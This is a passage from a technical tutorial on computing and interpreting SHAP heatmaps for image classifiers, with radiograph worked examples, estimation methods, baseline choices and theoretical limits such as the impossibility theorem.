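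The second bracket is the change in the output when region i appears and the regions in S are already visible. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of orders in which this change occurs. The n regions can appear in n! orders, and in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of these, exactly the regions in S come before i. φᵢ is therefore the average change that region i makes over all orders.

Suppose a radiograph consists of a lesion L, a film marker M and the background B. The classifier's probability for the finding is 0.1 with nothing visible, 0.5 with L, 0.4 with M, and 0.6 with both. Revealing B never changes it. The six orders give these changes:

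| Order | Change from L | Change from M | Change from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, M, B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| L, B, M | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B, L, M | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| M, L, B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| M, B, L | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B, M, L | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For L, the sets ∅, {M}, {B} and {M, B} have weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Adding L to them changes the output by 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, so the weighted sum is 0.3. The three SHAP values sum to 0.5, the difference between the full output of 0.6 and the base value of 0.1.

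The lesion alone adds 0.4 and the marker alone adds 0.3, but together they add 0.5 instead of 0.7. The Shapley value divides the overlap of 0.2 equally, taking 0.1 from each. A different network, in which the lesion always added 0.3 and the marker always added 0.2, would have the same SHAP values, so one number per region can't show whether the effects of two regions overlap or are independent.

The values also depend on which output the developer explains. If the probabilities above come from a sigmoid, the class score rises from −2.20 to 0.41, and the SHAP values on that scale are 1.50 for L and 1.10 for M. The lesion then accounts for 58% of the total instead of 60%. The difference is small here but can be large when some of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

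### What the uniqueness theorem says and assumes

The theorem of Lundberg and Lee applies to explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up. It requires three properties:

- Local accuracy: the base value plus all the feature values equals the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the original input gets a value of zero.
- Consistency: if a feature's effect in a second model is at least as large as in the first, whatever else is visible, its value in the second model is not lower.

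Local accuracy rules out some simpler methods. Revealing each region on its own gives 0.4 for L and 0.3 for M, which add up to more than the total change in output. Hiding each region in the complete image gives 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to less. Missingness has no effect when the explanation covers a whole image, because every region is present. The background instead gets zero because revealing it never changes the output.

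These three properties determine the Shapley values only when combined with symmetry, which requires two regions with the same effect in every situation to get the same value. Lundberg and Lee call symmetry redundant and conclude that the three properties are enough. But always revealing the regions in the order L, M, B, which gives values of 0.4, 0.1 and 0, also satisfies all three properties, even though it favours whichever region comes first. Shapley's theorem includes symmetry among its conditions, as Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) explain in *Shapley Values*.

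Even with symmetry, the result is unique only for a given division of the image and a given function v. The choice of v substantially affects the attributions, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer Shapley values to other ways of dividing the credit, but it is not evidence that a particular heatmap is faithful.

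### Why exact values are out of reach

Three regions have 8 subsets, and each additional region doubles the number. Sixteen regions have 65,536 subsets, which a classifier that processes 100 images a second can evaluate in 11 minutes. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses a 4 by 4 grid because 16 regions are few enough to compute the exact values and check the estimates against them.

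A grid of 14 by 14 patches, still coarse for a radiograph, has 2¹⁹⁶ subsets, or about 10⁵⁹. Using single pixels instead of patches gives even more. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022) consider a toy image of 10 by 10 pixels and an impossibly fast classifier that takes one nanosecond per run. Computing the exact SHAP values would still take tens of trillions of years. The problem is NP-hard in general, so a fast exact method that works for every classifier is unlikely to exist.

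### Kernel SHAP on superpixels

Kernel SHAP needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works even when the network runs on somebody else's server. For an image, the procedure is:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, perhaps 50.
2. Draw a random set of superpixels to keep and fill in the others.
3. Run the classifier on the result and record the output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which superpixels were visible.

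The coefficients of the linear model are the estimated SHAP values. For this to work, each set S must count in the regression with the weight

w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Software can apply the weights by drawing sets with these relative probabilities. With ten regions, a set of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a set of five. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and the full set, which forces the fitted model to match the output exactly in those two cases.

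In the three-region example, the six remaining sets all have a weight of 1/3. L alone raises the output by 0.4. M and B together raise it by 0.3, which leaves 0.2 of the total 0.5 for L. The regression gives L a value of 0.3, halfway between 0.4 and 0.2. Likewise, it gives M a value of 0.2, halfway between 0.3 and 0.1.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), an older method, fits the same kind of regression but with weights chosen by rule of thumb, so its coefficients are not in general Shapley values and can violate local accuracy or consistency.

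The error in Kernel SHAP comes mostly from sampling too few sets of superpixels. The popular SHAP software can add a penalty that favours small coefficients, which reduces the random error but biases the values. If a superpixel covers both the edge of a lesion and part of a marker, more sampling won't separate their contributions, because each superpixel gets a single value.

### Sampling orders instead

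Another approach is to reveal the regions one at a time in many random orders and average the change in the model's output when each region is revealed. This also needs only the model's outputs. Each order gives one change for every region, and these changes always add up to the difference between the outputs for the full image and the fully masked one.

Following each order with its reverse makes the estimate much more accurate. The order L, M, B gives L a value of 0.4 and its reverse gives 0.2, which averages to the exact answer of 0.3. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that one order and its reverse always give the exact answer when no more than two regions interact at a time. When three or more interact, the result can be badly wrong. In one of their examples with five features, a single order and its reverse gave a value of 1.48 when the exact figure was 0.60.

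Pairing also helps Kernel SHAP, where it means running each set together with its complement. It helps because SHAP values depend only on the differences v(S) − v(complement of S). The estimator in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* uses the same fact.

Neither approach is better in every respect. In a test with ten features, Mayer and Wüthrich found that a pair of orders gave a more precise estimate than a pair of sets. But a pair of orders took 20 evaluations and a pair of sets took only 2, so Kernel SHAP was more precise for the same amount of computation.

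### The partition explainer

The partition explainer in the SHAP software replaces random sampling with a hierarchy of regions. It cuts the image in half across its longer side, then cuts each half the same way, and so on. It also needs only the classifier's outputs.

Each of the two halves gets the average of two changes in the classifier's output, one measured with the other half hidden and one with it visible. The same rule then divides the credit within each half. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write this as a recursion and show that the number of classifier runs needed for a full hierarchy grows as 4 to the power of its depth. The software therefore splits the region with the largest total value next until it reaches a set limit on classifier runs.

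The result is an Owen value, a relative of the Shapley value for players who belong to teams. The method shows or hides regions elsewhere in the hierarchy as whole blocks, so it never tries most of the possible sets of regions. Its values can therefore differ from Shapley values. Suppose three regions raise the score by 1 only when all of them are visible. Each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the hierarchy first separates one region from the other two, that split alone changes the values to 1/2 for the single region and 1/4 for each of the others.

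The budget can cause two further errors. If the software never splits a region, it spreads the region's value evenly over its pixels, whatever the region contains. And if a region has strong evidence both for and against the class, its total can be near zero, so the software may leave it whole and show it as unimportant. A developer who suspects this can raise the budget and see whether new detail appears. Repeating the calculation with the same settings won't reveal the problem, because the calculation involves no random draws and returns the same map.

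Straight cuts also don't depend on what is in the picture. *ShapBPT* builds its hierarchy by merging neighbouring pixels and then neighbouring regions that have similar colours and a compact outline. Large regions therefore tend to follow the edges of objects, so the method needs fewer splits to isolate an object. In seven experiments, mostly on photographs, it did better on average than the partition explainer at matching the outlines of objects and in tests that add or remove pixels.

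The team also asked 20 people to rank four kinds of heatmap for each of four images. *ShapBPT* came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the partition explainer in 6%. This is evidence of plausibility, and people were already likely to prefer a map that follows the edges of objects. The advantage of *ShapBPT* may be smaller on radiographs, where an effusion often fades into the lung without a clear edge.

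### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP needs the whole network, including its weights and the activity in every layer. In return, it needs only about one forward and one backward pass for each baseline image. It adapts DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares the network's activity on two inputs:

1. Run the network on the image and on a baseline image.
2. For each unit, divide the change in its output by the change in its input. The result is a multiplier.
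3. Combine the multipliers from the last layer back to the pixels, as backpropagation does with gradients.
4. Multiply each pixel's result by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value.
5. Repeat with other baseline images and average.

Deep SHAP calculates SHAP values for small parts of the network and chains them together as if every part were linear. This assumption can cause errors, for example in a unit whose output is max(0, 2a + b − 1), where a and b both change from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the image. The output is 0 when neither input has changed, 1 when only a has, 0 when only b has and 2 when both have, so the exact Shapley values are 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b.

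Deep SHAP divides the rise in the output, from 0 to 2, by the rise in the sum inside the brackets, from −1 to 2. The resulting multiplier of 2/3 gives values of 1.33 for a and 0.67 for b. These add up to the correct total but are split wrongly between a and b, because the method doesn't account for b having no effect on its own. More computation will not remove this error, so *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* classes Deep SHAP as biased but free of random error once the baseline images are fixed.

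### Expected gradients

The SHAP software's GradientExplainer uses expected gradients, which need the gradients of the output with respect to the pixels but no special rule for each kind of layer. The method draws a random background image x′ and a random number α between 0 and 1, then blends the two images into x′ + α(x − x′). It computes the gradient for the blend and multiplies each pixel's gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The average over many draws estimates

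φᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)],

where E is the average over x′ and α, and f is the output.

This method fades all the pixels in together, whereas the Shapley formula adds them one at a time, so the two can disagree even with unlimited draws. For the unit max(0, 2a + b − 1), the gradient is zero over the first third of the path and (2, 1) over the rest. The method therefore converges on 1.33 for a and 0.67 for b, as Deep SHAP does, while the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5.

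Random error adds to that. In this example, the values from one draw sum to either 0 or 3, although the correct total is 2. With 20 draws, the number Rashid and colleagues used in their comparison, the average total has a standard error of 0.32. A total that is clearly off is a warning that the software needs more draws.

### h-Shap and its condition

For some tasks, exact Shapley values can be calculated much faster. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam designed h-Shap for classifiers that give a positive result whenever at least one part of the image contains the target. The method divides the image into quadrants and calculates their four Shapley values exactly, which takes 16 runs of the classifier. It discards every quadrant whose value is at or below a threshold, then divides the others again and continues down to a minimum size.

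If only one cell of a 64 by 64 grid matters, h-Shap takes at most 6 rounds and 96 runs. Under the stated condition, all the relevant parts have equal Shapley values, so h-Shap gives each the same share and everything else zero. The map has no negative values and does not rank the relevant parts by importance.

The medical test used photographs of blood smears, each 1,200 by 1,600 pixels, from a public malaria dataset. The network had to detect whether a smear contained at least one trophozoite, a growing form of the parasite, and it was right for more than 99% of test images. Teneggi and colleagues compared the heatmaps for 112 correctly detected positives with boxes that experts had drawn around the infected cells. h-Shap's heatmaps matched the boxes better than those of the other methods. h-Shap was also ten to a hundred times faster than the other SHAP methods, and only Grad-CAM was faster.

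Agreement with experts is usually weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the network. It is stronger evidence here, because a network that is nearly always right about infected cells probably responds to them. But the task was also chosen to suit the method. Finding lung nodules is a similar task, since one nodule anywhere in the image is enough for a positive result. Detecting cardiomegaly is different, because radiologists compare the width of the heart with that of the chest, and no small part of the image shows both.

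The condition can also fail when the regions become too small. In the malaria images, the map failed once the minimum region size fell to 5 by 5 pixels, because the network could not recognise a parasite from such a small piece of a cell. A lesion that lies across the border between quadrants causes a similar problem. Teneggi and colleagues suggest shifting the grid several times and averaging the maps.

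### Training a network to predict SHAP values

FastSHAP does the computation in advance by training a second network, the explainer, to output all the SHAP values for an image in one pass. This training doesn't require correct SHAP values for the training images. Instead, it compares the totals predicted from the explainer's values for random sets of regions with the classifier's actual outputs for those sets. The comparisons are weighted as in Kernel SHAP, so a perfect explainer would return exact SHAP values.

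Trained explainers are imperfect, and two training runs produce somewhat different ones. The error is hard to notice because running the same explainer again gives the same result. It is sensible to check the explainer's output against long Kernel SHAP runs on a few dozen images. Images from a new hospital need a new check, since the explainer may do worse on images unlike those in its training set.

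*Learning to estimate Shapley values with vision transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2023) adapts the idea to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Its method, ViT-Shapley, assigns a value to each patch, typically in the 14 by 14 grid, which has too many patches for exact calculation.

Training an explainer saves time only when there are many images to explain. The timings in *Learn to Rank* (2026) give a rough idea of how many, although its explainer ranks pixels by importance and does not estimate SHAP values. Training took about four and a half hours on four graphics processors. The explainer made up for that time after about 1,200, 14,000 or 19,000 images, depending on which of three slower methods it was compared with. A hospital that explains every radiograph would reach those numbers, but a developer who wants to inspect 200 errors would do better with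 Kernel SHAP or the partition explainer.

### How to read the values

A SHAP heatmap normally shows positive values in red and negative values in blue. Revealing a red region raised the output on average, and revealing a blue region lowered it. The values sum to the output minus the base value. If the base value for effusion is 0.1 and the output is 0.05, the values sum to −0.05, and the map may be mostly blue even though nothing in the image is unusual.

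SHAP values are in the units of the output they explain, unlike the rescaled colours of most class activation maps. A value of 0.3 means 30 percentage points if the output is a probability, or 0.3 points if it is a class score. Hiding the region would not necessarily lower the output by that amount. In the three-region example, hiding the lesion in the complete image lowers the probability by 0.2, from 0.6 to 0.4, because the marker still provides part of the evidence.

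Colour can mislead when regions differ in size. The partition explainer divides a region's value by its number of pixels, so a large region looks paler than a small one with the same total. In many superpixel maps, every pixel is coloured by the region's full value, which makes large regions look more important. As with class activation maps, comparing SHAP maps between patients requires a fixed colour scale, but with white at zero.

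### How to check that they add up

In the example, the check is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6, which matches the classifier's output. A mismatch often means that the software explained another class, mixed up scores and probabilities, or used a different baseline.

Passing the check proves less than it seems to. The single order L, M, B gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0, which add up perfectly and are still wrong. Several methods produce the right total by construction, however poor the individual values are:

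| Method | Access needed | Right total? | Random error? | Error that more sampling cannot remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs | Always | Yes | None for the chosen superpixels, unless a penalty is on |
| Random orders | Outputs | Always | Yes | None for the chosen regions |
| Partition explainer | Outputs | Always | No | Blocks of regions appear only as a whole |
| Deep SHAP | Whole network | Yes, if it has a rule for every layer | Only from drawing baselines | Treats each part as linear |
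| Expected gradients | Gradients | Only on average | Yes | Pixels fade in together |
| h-Shap | Outputs | No, the shares sum to 1 | No | The one-part-is-enough condition may fail |
| FastSHAP | Outputs during training | After a correction | Between training runs | Imperfect explainer |

FastSHAP's correction spreads the difference between the estimated and required totals evenly over all regions, and it also works for other estimates that miss the total. For example, if three regions have estimates of 0.33, 0.21 and 0.02 but the total should be 0.5, the estimates are 0.06 too high together. Subtracting 0.02 from each gives 0.31, 0.19 and 0. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* reports that this step always brings the estimates closer to the true values overall. But it can make a single value worse, for instance by giving a small negative value to a region that has no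 effect.

### How many samples to take

Random orders make the sampling error easy to see. In the three-region example, one order puts the lesion's value at 0.4 or 0.2 with equal probability. The standard error is therefore 0.1 for one order and 0.1/√k for the average of k orders:

| Random orders | Lesion's value, with standard error | Chance that the marker ranks level with or above the lesion |
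|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 ± 0.10 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.30 ± 0.05 | 31% |
| 25 | 0.30 ± 0.02 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.30 ± 0.01 | Less than one in a million |

Halving the error takes four times as many orders. With four orders, nearly a third of developers would fail to see that the lesion matters more than the marker. These figures are for orders drawn without their reverses. Adding the reverses would remove the error in this example, but some error would remain in a real network because it has interactions among more than two regions.

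Kernel SHAP originally came without any measure of this error. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, supplied one. Their rule is to stop when the largest standard error is below a chosen fraction t of the gap between the highest and lowest SHAP values. The number of samples needed is then about

(σ / (t × gap))²,

where σ is the largest standard error that a single sample would have. The developer estimates σ and the gap from a short first run. The same arithmetic works for orders. In the three-region example, σ is 0.1 and the gap is 0.3, so a t of 1% requires about 1,100 orders and a t of 5% about 45.

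For the standard version of Kernel SHAP, σ has no simple formula, so Covert and Lee estimate it by making several small independent runs, measuring how much the values vary between them, and scaling the result to the full number of samples. In tests on four datasets of tables rather than images, running each set with its complement reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 2.5 to almost 14, with an average of about nine.

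Images can need far more samples than tables because they usually have more regions than tables have columns. Kernel SHAP with 50 superpixels needs at least 49 different sets for a unique regression solution, and many more for a useful one. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain a small image of a handwritten digit pixel by pixel. When the baseline is a collection of background images, each set needs one model run per background image, so 1,000 sets and 50 background images take 50,000 runs.

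Sampling some regions more than others can help when many regions don't matter. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* compared the main sampling methods on three tabular datasets. Kernel SHAP with complements was the most accurate with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, the best methods were those that gave more samples to the features whose effects varied most. A radiograph cut into several hundred superpixels, most of them background, may well behave like the 280-feature dataset.

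A small standard error doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, since two regions may have nearly equal values. The developer can check the ranking by repeating the whole calculation with different random draws. If the top regions change order, the developer should either take more samples or treat those regions as tied. Anyone who publishes the map should report the estimation method, the baseline, the number of samples and the remaining error, because readers need them to tell a weak attribution from noise.

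## How to fill in hidden regions, and what a SHAP value implies

SHAP values depend on the baseline, which supplies the pixels that replace a hidden region. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) in the Shapley formula as the network's expected output given the visible regions. For a radiograph with one lung hidden, this is the average output over all radiographs that match this one outside that lung. Nobody has such a collection, so Lundberg and Lee propose two approximations. The first fills the hidden regions from other images, which assumes that the regions are independent. The second fills them with average values, which also assumes that the network is linear. Neither assumption holds for a neural network that classifies radiographs.

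### What each baseline compares a region with

| Baseline | What the region is compared with | When the masked image is unlike the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Solid black | Nearly always, because of the sharp-edged blocks |
| Mean colour | Featureless grey | Nearly always, for the same reason |
| Blur | The same region without fine detail | When sharp structures such as ribs end abruptly in a blur |
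| Inpainting | What a generative model expects there, given the visible part | Seldom, if the generative model is good |
| Background set of real images | The same region in other patients | Often, because anatomy doesn't line up at the edges |
| Dropping patches | No information from that patch | No invented pixels, but training normally uses complete images |

Only networks that accept an incomplete set of patches, such as vision transformers, allow the last option.

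Filling hidden regions with blur can miss a large effusion, because a smooth white area looks much the same after blurring, while a fine rib edge changes far more. When filling with the mean colour, it helps to check which colour zero represents in the software. Many programs first subtract the average brightness from each image, so filling with zeros produces grey instead of black.

What SHAP values explain depends on which patients are in the background set. With healthy patients, they explain why this score differs from that of a healthy chest, and with a random sample, they explain why it differs from the average. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider this choice useful. For a refused loan applicant, a baseline with the same age attributes none of the refusal to age, which the applicant can't change. But the choice can also hide a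 shortcut. If every background image comes from the same ward as the image being explained and shows the same metal marker, replacing the marker changes nothing and its SHAP value is zero, however much the network depends on it.

### When darkness is the evidence

Take a classifier with a single pixel as input and the output f(x) = 1 − x, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A black pixel gives the highest possible output, 1. With only one feature, the SHAP value is the output for the image minus the output for the baseline:

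- With a black baseline, it is f(0) − f(0) = 1 − 1 = 0.
- With a white baseline, it is f(0) − f(1) = 1 − 0 = 1.

A black baseline gives a dark pixel no credit, even when its darkness is the only evidence. This matters for radiographs, where air looks dark. Air around a collapsed lung appears as a dark area without the lung's fine markings, and painting that area black may hardly change it. An effusion is white, so the same baseline removes it. Two heatmaps from one network could therefore differ in quality only because one finding is dark and the other is light.

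A grey baseline has the same problem with grey pixels, because it gives them no credit even if the output depends on them. Suppose the output is 1 for a mid-grey pixel and 0 for a black or white one. The mid-grey pixel has a SHAP value of 0 with a mid-grey baseline, but 1 with a background set of one black and one white image. These two images average to mid-grey, so replacing a background set with its average image can change the SHAP values.

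Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, studied this problem with Inception V4, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They used integrated gradients, which has a single baseline image, and expected gradients, which extends it. With a baseline of one constant colour, integrated gradients gave no importance to pixels of that colour, even when they were part of the object. The alternatives they tried included the image furthest in brightness from the original, a blurred copy, random noise and samples of training images. The furthest image avoids the colour problem, but it still carries a lot of information about the original, so it doesn't represent missing information.

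They then removed the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 correctly classified photographs and measured how quickly the class score fell. Baselines of training images or uniform noise did better than most others. Blur did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so the ranking partly reflected the match between the baseline and the test. When they instead removed a box around the centre of each heatmap, all baselines performed alike and only slightly better than random noise. They did not name a best baseline.

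*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients with training images often overrates irrelevant background. In a radiograph, the method could credit the area outside the body because other patients' images look different there.

### When the network responds to the mask

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks classify what remains visible or respond to the mask. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They painted the patches black for a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and left them out of the input for ViT-S, a small vision transformer.

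As more patches turned black, the ResNet increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the team removed the least important patches first. With a quarter of the image black, the new predictions had little to do with the original ones. The transformer often kept its prediction when large parts of the image were missing. When the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one.

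These results are a problem for SHAP when it hides regions with black patches. When software reveals regions in a random order, the hidden share falls evenly from 100% to zero, so about three quarters of the images have more than a quarter of their area hidden. If a radiograph network responds as the ResNet did, most of the outputs used to compute its SHAP values will partly reflect the black patches.

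Jain and colleagues measured how the baseline colour affects LIME, which uses the same kind of masked images as Kernel SHAP. They explained each prediction with eight baseline colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the explanations agreed little more than random ones would. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because dropping a patch involves no colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they are faithful.

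Retraining the ResNet on images with half of the patches blacked out greatly reduced the problem. But the retrained network may rely on different evidence than the original, so an explanation of it doesn't explain the original. A developer who wants to use this remedy should train with masks from the start and deploy that network.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared 11 baselines on more than 20,000 explanations for a ResNet and a vision transformer. They measured how much information each baseline removed and how far it moved the image from what the network had learned to process. None of the existing baselines did well on both. When they filled the entire image, most still led the network to predict some class with confidence, so an image that looks empty to a person isn't necessarily neutral for the network. You can check this by running the network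 on a fully masked radiograph. If it gives an effusion probability of 0.7, even a patient with a probability of 0.6 gets SHAP values that sum to a negative number.

To fill in hidden regions, Picard and colleagues search for an image that sets all the inputs to the network's last layer to zero. In the radiograph classifier, the 1,024 means would then be zero and each class score would equal its constant b. This method removed more information than the existing baselines while staying closer to the training images. The resulting image differs between networks, and the search may not find the best one. They developed the method for deletion tests, which have the same masking problem, but expect it to also help explanation methods that mask images.

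Inpainting produces the most natural images but can restore the evidence that was hidden. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow around them. If the software hides the snow, the generative model paints more snow, because the rest of the image shows a husky in a snowy scene. If the software hides the dog, the generative model may paint snow there too, which adds evidence for the husky class.

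### Conditional and interventional SHAP

The problem with inpainting is part of a wider dispute about how to define v. The conditional version, which Lundberg and Lee used in their definition, is

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

where X is a random image and X_S = x_S means that it matches the explained image in the regions S. Good inpainting approximates this. The interventional version, also called marginal, is

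v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)],

where R is the set of hidden regions and X_R comes from random images regardless of what is visible. A background set approximates this, and so does Kernel SHAP in practice.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional version is the right one, and that Lundberg and Lee's approximation is therefore better than their definition. Their main example has two features that always have the same value and a model that uses only the first. It carries over directly to the metal marker. Suppose half of the patients have an effusion, and the marker appears on their radiographs and no others. A network outputs 1 if it detects fluid and 0 otherwise, ignoring the marker. For a patient with fluid and a marker, the two versions give:

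| Visible | Conditional output | Interventional output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fluid only | 1 | 1 |
| Marker only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP value of the fluid** | **0.25** | **0.5** |
| **SHAP value of the marker** | **0.25** | **0** |

The conditional version credits the marker because seeing it reveals that the patient has fluid. A second network that used only the marker would have the same conditional values, because the two networks agree on every real patient. Its interventional values, however, would be 0 for the fluid and 0.5 for the marker. A developer checking whether a network relies on a shortcut such as the marker therefore needs the interventional version.

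Sundararajan and Najmi make a similar objection. Conditional SHAP can break the rule that a feature the model never uses gets a value of zero. In a linear model of diabetes, it gave non-zero values to seven of the ten features even though those seven had no influence on the output. Conditional SHAP is also very sensitive to sparse data. If no other training example shares any feature value with the one being explained, every feature gets the same SHAP value. This would happen with radiographs, because no two patients have identical pixels in a whole region. Software therefore needs a definition of which radiographs count as similar, and the attributions depend on that definition.

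They recommend using a single baseline and show that the resulting Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy a list of conditions on the model itself, including that features the model doesn't use get zero attribution. Like the uniqueness theorem for SHAP, this result leaves the choice of baseline to the user. They also acknowledge that a black baseline creates unrealistic images that mix black and real pixels.

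*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that both versions have serious faults. The interventional version needs the model's output for combinations that never occur, such as one patient's heart beside another's lungs. The model has learned little about such inputs, but its outputs for them affect the explanation. The paper describes an attack that exploits this, in which a model discriminates against people on real data but behaves fairly on the unrealistic inputs that Kernel SHAP creates, so its SHAP values make it look fair.

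Conditional SHAP avoids these inputs but requires a model of how all the features relate to each other. Its values also depend on which features the user lists. Suppose that fluid alone or a marker alone raises the expected output by 1, and that both together also raise it by 1. Each gets a value of 1/2. Now suppose that the network ignores a second marker that always appears with the first. If the user lists the second marker as a separate region, all three regions get 1/3. The fluid's value falls from 1/2 to 1/3 although the network's output is the same for every real patient.

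Kumar and colleagues note that the conditional version can reveal indirect influence, for example when a model uses a stand-in for a protected characteristic. It remains common outside imaging, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls it standard. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third approach, which includes what is known about how features cause one another in the real world. Janzing and colleagues deliberately leave out these causal relationships because they want to explain what the program does with its inputs, whatever produced them.

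### A SHAP value is not the effect of removal

Even with a perfect baseline, a region's SHAP value doesn't measure the effect of removing that region. In the three-region example, the marker has a SHAP value of 0.2, but hiding it in the complete image lowers the probability by only 0.1.

The difference can be much larger. If there is fluid on both sides and either side alone raises the output from 0 to 1, each side has a SHAP value of 0.5, but hiding only one of them changes nothing. Hiding a region can also change the output when its SHAP value is zero. Suppose the output is 0.3 with two regions hidden, 0.5 with either one visible and 0.3 with both visible. Each region adds 0.2 when it is revealed first and subtracts 0.2 when it is revealed second, so its SHAP value is zero, but hiding either one in the complete image raises the output from 0.3 to 0.5.

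Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show that SHAP can give irrelevant features non-zero values and relevant features a value of zero. They regard such mismatches as a fundamental flaw. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and that would lose this guarantee if any feature were dropped from it.

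One of their examples has three yes-or-no features. The output equals feature 2 if feature 1 is present and feature 3 if it is absent. This could represent a network that checks one sign (feature 2) in frontal radiographs and another (feature 3) in side views. For a frontal radiograph without the first sign but with the second, the output is 0. The view and the missing first sign guarantee this output, so feature 3 is irrelevant. But if all combinations are equally likely, the SHAP values for features 1, 2 and 3 are −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8. Feature 3 gets a positive value because SHAP also includes cases in which the view is hidden and the image might be a side view.

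*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one in models with any number of yes-or-no features.

Whether this is an error depends on what the user wants to know. The model uses feature 3 for other inputs, so a non-zero value is consistent with the rule that only unused features must get zero. SHAP explains the difference from an average input, whereas Huang and Marques-Silva ask what guarantees this particular output. Their criterion also seems hard to apply to images. The output must stay the same whatever the other regions contain, and with a neural network this may require fixing nearly the whole image. They propose a score based on listing all the irreducible sets, but acknowledge that it is difficult to compute for complex models. Still, their example refutes the common reading of heatmaps that changing a highlighted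 region would change the prediction. Feature 3 has a SHAP value of 1/8, but changing it alone would not change this prediction.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such failures are not limited to a few special examples. They consider a user who wants to know how the output responds to changes in one feature near its current value. The user might ask whether brightening a pixel raises the output, or whether the pixel matters at all. The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

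- Completeness: this is local accuracy under another name.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires a sufficiently rich class of models. For any behaviour near the current value, the class must contain models that share that behaviour but follow different straight lines further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Some of the baseline values must also lie outside the range the user is asking about.

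A test based on the attribution has a sensitivity, the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and a specificity, the chance of correctly reporting its absence. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate both for the least favourable model in the class. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "yes" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so the sum is 1 in both cases. According to the theorem, no test relying only on a complete and linear attribution can exceed a sum of 1, so none can guarantee better results than random guessing.

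The proof uses the model's freedom to change far from the current value. Take one pixel with a brightness of 0.5 and a black baseline. Two networks behave as follows:

| | Output between 0.4 and 0.6 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0 | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | x | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Network B | 1 − x | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Two models of a single pixel, A and B, can have the same SHAP value but respond differently to a small change. When the pixel is at 0.5, brightening it slightly raises A's output and lowers B's, but both models have a SHAP value of 0.3. By completeness, that value is the output at 0.5 minus the output at 0, so it doesn't depend on the slope at 0.5. Changing the output at 0 can therefore produce any other SHAP value without changing the model's behaviour near 0.5, with straight lines connecting the output at 0 to the outputs near 0.5. Linearity extends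 the argument to many features, because the constructed model can depend on just one of them.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not prove that SHAP is wrong for a particular radiograph classifier. Training may seldom produce networks like A and B. The conclusion might not apply to real networks if they belong to a narrower class of models. SHAP correctly identifies each feature's effect in linear models, for example.

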